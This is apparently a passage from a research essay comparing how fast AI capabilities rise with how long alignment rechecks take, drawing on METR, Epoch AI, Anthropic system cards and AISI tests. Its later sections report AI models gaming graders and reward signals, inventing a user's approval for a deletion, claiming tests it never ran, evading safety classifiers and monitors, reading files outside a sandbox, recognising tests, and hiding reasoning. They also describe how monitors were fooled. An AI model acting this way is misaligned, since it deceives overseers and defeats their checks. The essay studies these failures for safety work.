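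A single model's horizon is much harder to estimate than the trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months after it, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Based on these estimates, the horizon more than doubled in that time. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about thirteenfold.

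The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data. Cotra adds that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them.

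Errors in the human times distort the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. The trend might not hold if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the available data could not test whether it did.

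METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A modest improvement could raise a model's horizon from two minutes to 30 and be mistaken for a large jump in capability.

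The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, ends "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

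Alignment checks also depend on well-designed evaluations, so a model with these strengths and weaknesses could speed up the coding for its successor more than the work of checking that successor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models score close to zero on it and later ones score close to perfect. Epoch AI works around this by linking many benchmarks through models tested on more than one. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

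Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a mathematics index that it built in a similar way. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a set to 1, that chance rises to 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a model two units above it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers, and Epoch AI then rescales them to match the ECI.

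Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch AI figure of 16.6 points a year for the frontier, a little above the 14 points used in the earlier worked example.

Epoch AI also tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date, to four measures. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, up to six months ahead. There was strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then followed a trend two to three times as steep as that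 of the other models.

Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. If the straight lines are right, a developer can expect next year's rate to resemble this year's, but if progress follows one of the accelerating curves, a schedule of checks that is adequate now will become too slow.

The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend.

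WeirdML is weak evidence that progress was steady, but it is a good reason not to generalise from the other three. Those focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. None of the four directly measures the abilities most likely to undermine an alignment test, such as a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

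The frontier trend also combines models from different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running forum thread that began that year, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no break at that time, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. A developer has to recheck its own models, so the relevant rate is its own, which may double in a year when the industry trend is steady or stay flat in a year when that trend changes.

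Older scores are very uncertain. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of about 126, with a range of 115 to 133. That 18-point range is larger than a year of progress at the recent rate.

### Pretraining loss

At each point in a text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

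overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of around 50%.

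Loss values look close together, but loss has a practical advantage over benchmarks because developers don't have to keep writing harder questions. Lorica notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how they fit the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten.

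The first of those lines hides a long plateau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, explains this pattern by arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and put two years of research into a single model in about March 2026. Larger training runs followed.

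On that account, much of the sevenfold speed-up is a backlog clearing. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 averages only about 0.04 a year if it is spread evenly between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and late 2026. The backlog theory implies a slower rate in 2027 than a lasting acceleration would, because a backlog runs out. Either way, testers in 2026 had to check each model when it arrived.

Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI's test text is a small sample of code, which could distort the trend because newer models train on more code. Ivanov checked for this by testing models with public weights on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection. Losses on the three correlated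 strongly, so the choice of code probably isn't distorting the trend much.

The more serious objection is that loss misses most of the gains from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI and almost no change in loss. GPT-4o and o3, the two models with similar loss compared earlier, are 22 ECI points apart. At 16.6 points a year, that gain would take about sixteen months, but o3 came out only eleven months after GPT-4o. A developer tracking only loss would have seen no reason to recheck alignment when moving from GPT-4o to o3, even though the two models differ in the kind of training that shapes a model's conduct.

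The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling quickly but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Techkoll reports METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores without changing loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from better use of output in one period and from better base models in the next, while the index rose at a similar speed throughout.

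Ivanov used 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much AI progress a base model's loss fails to show. When base models had the same loss, the ECI scores of the finished models still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models with public weights gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress would not have appeared in loss. The uncertainty range for that share is 35% to 75%, and the share may differ for companies that keep their weights private. Missing this much progress is a serious weakness in any plan to limit development by loss alone.

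Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic had no comparable plateau beforehand. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their values aren't directly comparable.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores describe released models, but the first models to need rechecking are internal. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to METR's description, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evidence included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and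 interviews with staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

The evidence of faster progress that outsiders can inspect comes largely from Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which progress was about 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz explains that, from public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace didn't lastingly change. The scores of later internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

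The data in METR's graph fit more than one estimate of how much progress sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph with different trend lines. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year after the break, but a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. This second fit treats part of the gain as a one-time jump rather than as faster progress. A developer planning its checks would need a long check at the jump and a moderately faster schedule afterwards if the second fit is right, or a schedule about twice as fast throughout if METR's is.

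The cause is also disputed. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have later had the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024. Each company's progress sped up about twofold once, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup. If reinforcement learning explains both, Anthropic's new rate could level off as OpenAI's did. If the main cause is AI research assistance, the rate should keep rising because each better model helps to build the next one.

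Outsiders cannot easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and describe what was missing. Even the full record might not settle the question, because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine it.

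### When a test goes from never to always

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured what looks like the most abrupt jump of 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and told the models to break in.

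GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK's hardest cybersecurity test. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). Experts had spent five months building the test network, and the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes. The institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

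A test that takes many steps, such as breaking into a network, can go from never passed to always passed while the underlying ability rises steadily, because a model that fails at one step fails the test. In Epoch AI's formula, such a test could behave like a question with a high value of a, which sets how sharply the success rate rises with ability. Suppose the test's difficulty is 155 on some index and a is 1 per point. A model at 150 would then succeed in 0.7% of runs, and a model at 160 in 99.3%. Over 12 runs, the weaker model would have a 92% chance of never succeeding, and the stronger one a 92% chance of never failing. The two models are ten points apart, or about seven months of progress at 16.6 points a year.

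The numbers are invented, and the results fit a real jump in hacking ability equally well. A pass-or-fail score cannot separate the two explanations. To tell them apart, testers would need to know how far GPT-5.6 Sol got before it failed, and whether the models between it and GPT-6 Astra got further. The score also cannot measure any difference between the two Astra models, since both succeeded every time.

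For the owner of a similar network, though, the change is sudden whether or not ability rose smoothly, because the next model could get in where the previous one could not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Zero Energy had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so a well-defended real network would be harder to break into.

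### Why capability has no natural unit

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature. A benchmark can usually rank two models correctly, but a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may be a much bigger or smaller improvement than a ten-point gain at the top. Claims that progress is exponential, or that one model was a big leap, therefore depend partly on the scale.

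The formula behind the mathematics index shows why more data would not solve this. When a = 1, the odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − b). If we define a new ability score A = e^θ and a new difficulty score B = e^b, the odds become A/B. The predictions for every question stay the same, so no test result could favour one scale over the other. But a series of models that gains one unit of θ a year follows a straight line on the first scale, while its score on the second multiplies by about 2.7 every year.

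The choice of scale can also create or remove a jump. Four models released six months apart might have time horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 16 hours. The last model looks like a breakthrough if gains are measured in hours (1, 2 and 12), but its gain is only twice the size of the others if they are measured in doublings (1, 1 and 2). If tasks of 4 to 16 hours were nearly equal in difficulty, as Fithian found for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the last gain could be smaller than the others when measured by difficulty.

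The scale affects how far testers seem to have fallen behind. The table shows how much each measure would change during an eight-week alignment check, at its pace before and after its most recent speed-up. For the two indexes, the earlier pace is the recent one divided by 1.9.

| Measure | Change in eight weeks, earlier pace | Change in eight weeks, recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 20% longer | 38% longer |
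| Public ECI | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Anthropic's own index | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.003 lower | 0.024 lower |

On the first three measures, a model now changes about twice as much during an eight-week check as it used to. On the fourth, OpenAI's loss, it changes seven times as much, and the loss now falls slightly more in eight weeks than it did in a whole year before 2026. To keep the unchecked gain at its earlier level, testers would have to finish in about four weeks by the first three measures and in just over one week by the fourth.

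Neither answer is right in general, because none of these scales was built to predict when alignment results expire. The ratio rT/D works on any scale if the validity margin D is about the same size throughout. If results stay valid across four points near a score of 130 but only two near 150, then at a constant rate of progress on the index they expire twice as fast near 150. The paired tests that estimate D could also help researchers find a better scale, on which equal gains go with equal changes in behaviour. That scale might measure something narrow, such as the ability to recognise a test, which neither the ECI nor pretraining loss directly tracks.

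## What checking alignment again involves and how long each step takes

Revalidation time is harder to estimate than the rate of capability gain because developers publish a lot about what they test but very little about how long the testing takes. Some of the most detailed accounts are Anthropic's system cards, the testing reports it publishes with each major model. Anthropic puts the alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, at over a hundred hours of expert time. For Mythos 5.1, from September, it gives only "many person-days". A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of work for one person but little more than a day for ten, so readers can't work out the calendar time from either figure.

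### The automated audit

In an automated behavioural audit, an AI investigator puts the new model into simulated situations and looks for bad behaviour. It can play the user, invent the results of the model's actions, or rewind a conversation and try another approach. A separate AI judge then scores each session on several dozen traits, such as deceiving users or acting recklessly. Anthropic ran 2,600 of these sessions on Opus 4.8, using about 1,300 scenarios. Three months later it ran about 4,100 sessions on Mythos 5.1, using about 2,100 scenarios.

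The audit can show how a model behaves in situations that nobody would want to create for real, such as another AI asking for help copying itself to an unauthorised server. Anthropic can reuse the scenarios from one model to the next, but it has to run them again on each new model. For Opus 4.8, it reused the audit from Mythos Preview and added 23 scenarios that began with real staff sessions, chosen because they offered a good chance to undermine the company's safety work. For Mythos 5.1, it added measures of sandbox escapes. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, so it also has to run older models through any scenarios it adds.

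Test scenarios also become less useful as models learn to recognise them. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 how likely sessions were to be tests, the model easily told fully simulated sessions from real ones. It had more trouble with sessions that continued real staff work on a working, sandboxed computer. Tests of this second kind give better evidence but take more effort to build.

The forum post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* objects that the audit will always miss some failures because AI models both conduct and grade it. Its example is a reward-hacking version of Opus that Anthropic trained, which passed the company's automated alignment tests with a slightly improved overall score. A bad audit result is therefore more informative than a good one.

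### Records of training and staff use

Developers can start reviewing training episodes before the model is ready to audit. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. An older model summarised them and rated how worrying they were, and researchers read the summaries. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. For example, it sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch.

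This review can catch bad behavior while training is still rewarding it. Anthropic found that cheating earned Mythos 5.1 a reward in about 0.06% of episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Yet on tasks it shared with other recent models, Mythos 5.1 tried to cheat in about 20% of episodes. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* suggests that Anthropic's training tasks and graders had improved faster than the model's ability to exploit them. If so, the low rate of successful cheating is weak evidence of whether the model would cheat where the graders are weaker.

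The developer can reuse the review software, but each training run produces new episodes, so it has to repeat the review. It also has to recheck old training tasks for loopholes like the login screens that Mythos 5.1 exploited.

Staff and selected outside users then try the model in their own work. They notice problems that nobody had thought to test for, such as Opus 4.8's habit of telling people to go to bed. An AI monitor also reads records of staff sessions. It found that Fable 5.1 had passed a check requiring the user's approval for a deletion by inventing a quotation in which the user approved. In another case, an AI grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's work, and the model planned to fill that space with passing test results so that the grader wouldn't see the failures.

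Such behaviour is rare. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. But a developer cannot use records from an older model to tell how often a new one does this, so it has to start again and collect records from the new model.

Anthropic can reuse a monitor on a new model, but it has to test again whether the monitor works. In one test, Anthropic tells a model to do an ordinary job on a Linux machine while secretly doing a harmful one. Mythos Preview completed the harmful job undetected in 15% of attempts. Anthropic later upgraded the monitor, and Mythos 5.1 succeeded against it in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The better monitor roughly offset the new model's greater stealth, but Anthropic could only learn this by testing the two together.

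A person can also play the misbehaving AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find the same attack very hard.

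### Examining internals and using outside testers

Some failures are hard to recognise from a model's words alone. Anthropic has a tool that describes in English a model's internal activity at a given point in a text. An AI investigator used it on transcripts that other checks had flagged. In one, Mythos 5.1 had written two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one clearly won in its test runs, but it had not run any tests. According to the tool's description, the model "never actually ran it in the session".

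That kind of reading can help distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. However, Anthropic's analysis used internal activity only from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, and later training may have changed what the tool would find. The method can be applied to a new model, but the tool may need refitting because it interprets the activity of a particular network.

Outside testers can catch problems that a developer's own staff miss. For example, an outside partner discovered Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox. AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.8 by having it act as a research agent at an AI company and checking whether it sabotaged safety research. The model never started any sabotage, but when AISI inserted the start of an attempt into its history, it continued the attempt 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview.

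AISI also asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. It was right 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. AISI advises caution in interpreting its sabotage results, partly because the model can often tell the two apart.

Anthropic does not say how long AISI's tests took. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, but it was measuring the model's ability to do AI research, not its alignment. METR called its assessment preliminary. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that deeper tests of dangerous capabilities take from a few days to a couple of weeks, but its estimate does not cover alignment tests either. These figures are useful for planning, but they do not show how long an adequate outside test of alignment would take.

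### The written assessment and its reviewers

The developer then has to judge the risk from its results. Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes occasional Risk Reports that cover all its models together. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Much of the written argument can be reused. Less than three weeks after that report, Anthropic decided that its case largely still applied to Mythos 5.1 and updated only a few claims. It acknowledged that the evidence from its alignment assessment was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. Accepting weaker evidence let Anthropic reach a conclusion sooner, and it did not think this changed its overall confidence much, since it had several other kinds of evidence.

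Anthropic also used Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the Mythos 5.1 assessment with the staff's internal discussions. The model found no material misrepresentation, but it noted that the draft's list of blind spots omitted some gaps staff had identified, including limited coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. This kind of review is probably quick, but it relies on a model that has its own alignment problems.

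METR provided a more independent check by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy. The first version was dated 11 February 2026, and METR received a revised one 20 days later, on 3 March. METR's summary does not give the length of the review itself. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it pointed to some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was more confident that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

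METR relied even more heavily on later evidence when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether Opus 4.6 or weaker models could automate research. It found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as negative. METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence, including its own evaluations, that appeared after the model's release and so could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release it.

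Reviewers also need extensive access to the developer's documents, data and staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critique by its own staff, sample data from alignment tests and interviews with key employees. Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times. METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor issues to three significant and nine minor ones, which suggests that the extra rounds improved the report.

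A broader review can take even longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered the month ending 16 March and came out in May, about nine weeks later.

### The slowest chain sets the total

Few of these steps have a published duration, but their order is clearer. The table shows the published durations for steps in Anthropic's process and what each step has to wait for.

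| Step | Published duration | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training | None | The first training episodes |
| Automated audit | None | A usable snapshot, then the final model |
| Pilot use and monitoring | None | Permission for staff to use the model, then enough sessions |
| Examination of internals | None | A snapshot and, for targeted searches, flagged transcripts |
| Outside testing | 10 business days for one set of capability tests; none for alignment | A snapshot and access to it |
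| Written assessment | None | Results from the other tests |
| Outside review | None; 20 days between two versions of one report | A full draft and the evidence behind it |

Several steps can run in parallel, so the total time depends on the longest sequence of steps that can't overlap. Suppose that after training ends, an audit takes one week, outside testing takes two, and staff need four weeks to produce enough sessions. If all three start together, the evidence is ready after four weeks. Writing then takes one week and review takes two, so revalidation takes seven weeks instead of the ten it would take to do every step in sequence.

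An instant audit would save no time in this example. If staff produced the sessions in one week instead of four, the total would fall to five weeks, and outside testing would become the slowest source of evidence. The audit length, A, in the earlier formula for revalidation time should therefore be the length of this whole chain.

Pilot use may often be the slowest part, because rare failures take many sessions to find. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction q of sessions, the chance that it never appears in n sessions is about e^(−qn), which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3/q. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which takes 15 days at 20,000 sessions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million sessions takes 150 days. If the monitor recognises only half the cases, both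 times double.

A developer can collect evidence from real use faster by giving the model to more people, but this exposes more of its systems to a model it has not finished checking. Revalidation that depends on real use cannot be complete before internal use begins. A quick check beforehand, like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, can only help the developer decide whether the model is safe enough to start using internally. OpenAI's process has the same limit, because OpenAI cannot review alerts from staff use until staff have used the model. Simulated deployment could supply some of the evidence earlier if the simulations are realistic.

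Long tasks also set a minimum time for testing that adding computers cannot reduce. If a task takes a model a week, a thousand copies can attempt it at once, but none will finish in less than a week. Developers can shorten the overall process by testing early snapshots while training continues, as AISI did with Opus 4.8, but they then have to check that the results still apply to the final model.

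### Retraining reopens the tests

Repairs make the recheck take longer. Suppose that in the seven-week example, staff using the model find a fault at the end of the fourth week, and the repair takes a week. If the developer then repeats all the tests, the total rises to 12 weeks. The developer may not need to repeat every test after a very small repair, but it needs some evidence that the repair's effects are small.

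Anthropic has sometimes avoided this delay by leaving the repair for the next model. It removed the faulty computer-use environments from future training runs but released Mythos 5.1 with the habit of guessing passwords. This shortens the wait for the current model but leaves users with a known fault. Testers of the next model also see the effects of the repair together with those of other training changes.

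Fixing an alignment problem can also have side effects. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents had made it more dishonest, so it left that training out for Opus 4.8. In a simulated vending business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same misconduct, but it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals, which a test for dishonesty alone would have missed.

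Retraining can also hide a problem without fixing it. If a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and also for mentioning them in its written reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. A developer that counted only the mentions would think the training had worked. In its 2025 review, METR raised a related concern that Claude Opus 4 might be able to hide misaligned goals without writing about them in its reasoning, especially if training had put pressure on what it wrote there.

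Reviewing training and monitoring how staff use a model both involve reading the model's reasoning, so penalizing that reasoning can weaken the tools needed to check the repair. Repeating the same tests would not reveal the problem and could even produce better results than before.

Testers can reduce this risk by comparing what a model does with what it tells the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, the solution to a coding task is already in the files, and testers check whether the model admits to using it. Mythos 5.1 used the solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. A test like this can still catch an undisclosed shortcut after the model has stopped mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. If the developer has no such test for the fault it repaired, it also has to build one, which adds to the revalidation time.

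## How the time needed for the checks has changed since 2023

According to press reports, OpenAI's safety testers had about six months with a new flagship model in 2023, and by 2025 some had less than a week. Nobody has published a matching figure for the time they needed, so any claim about how that has changed has to be based on changes in the work. AI systems now do much of the testing and some of the repair, which shortens the checks. But newer models recognise more tests as tests and take on longer tasks, which makes the checks longer.

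### How long testers have had

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives the testing period as six months. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the people assessing OpenAI's models had recently been given just days to do so. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Financial Times also reported that the company was putting fewer resources into testing and less time into reducing risks.

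When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. A policy can commit a company to certain tests without showing how long the testers had to run them. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so siloed that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

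The drop from months to days is probably real, but the two figures are hard to compare because one describes a single model, while the other comes from unnamed people and covers only some evaluations. Testers in 2023 also had to invent many of their methods, and reusing a test takes less time than designing one. Meanwhile, some outside checks became broader. In 2025, before the release of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assessed the models' risks as well as their capabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the GPT-5 assessment as a big step forward.

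In early 2026, the time needed for one alignment check clearly exceeded the time spent on it. Anthropic gave the safety lab Apollo Research an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February, so Apollo had at most 12 days. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model showed so much evaluation awareness that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Another month with the same tests might not have helped, because Apollo needed better ones.

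METR had similar trouble with Opus 4.6. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". It noted that a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave, is less informative if the model can tell that the situation is artificial.

Outside reviews can also arrive too late for the model they concern. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. By then Anthropic had already reused the report's argument for a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR published another review of the same Risk Report on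 5 November.

A growing share of the checking also happens outside the period between a model's completion and its release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than one-off assessments of a model at its public release. A developer that works this way could spend only a few days on final tests after months of collecting evidence. A short testing period is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove the checks were inadequate.

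### Audits and repairs that AI can do

Automated auditing saves the most time on work that people would otherwise do one conversation at a time. Petri, a public tool from Anthropic, pairs an AI investigator with an AI judge, as the company's own audits do, and starts from short scenario descriptions called seeds. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that Petri's default set has 173 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and used 101 of the seeds. If a person took an hour to play out and score each of those 101 seeds, they would need two and a half working weeks, while copies of a model can run them all at once.

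An audit reveals less than its number of scores suggests. The researchers kept only the eight of 38 dimensions that concerned misalignment and distinguished one model from another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both investigator and judge, so misbehaviour it tends to overlook could go undetected at both steps.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents, built because human audits take time and are hard to validate. One investigates a model for hidden goals, another builds tests for a given behaviour, and a third holds hundreds of conversations with the model to look for worrying behaviour. Anthropic tested them on models with planted flaws. The investigator found the flaw 42% of the time when it pooled the results of many investigations, and the third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. These results are useful for a quick first pass, but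 a developer relying on the third agent alone would have missed three behaviours, and nobody knows how many flaws a real model has.

Tools that read a model's internal activity can help such agents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activity from the description alone. The rebuilding only works if the description carries information about the activity, but the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Auditing agents with this tool did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without seeing its training data. Both copies start from the model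 under study, so a new pair has to be trained for each new model.

AI can also shorten repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, checked the benchmark scores and tried again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same benchmarks.

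Training a model against a benchmark can teach it to pass without making it aligned, so it matters more that the fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But a model that a single GPU can train in half an hour is far smaller than a frontier model. The study also covered only failures that researchers already knew how to measure, so it suggests a shorter repair time, F, for known faults but reveals little about unknown ones.

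Automated searches for ways to misuse a model may already match a large group of people. Anthropic aimed to find as many serious ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards that had run for nearly five months. Such searches are easier to automate than judging alignment because a successful attack is fairly easy to recognise.

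### Tests that newer models recognise

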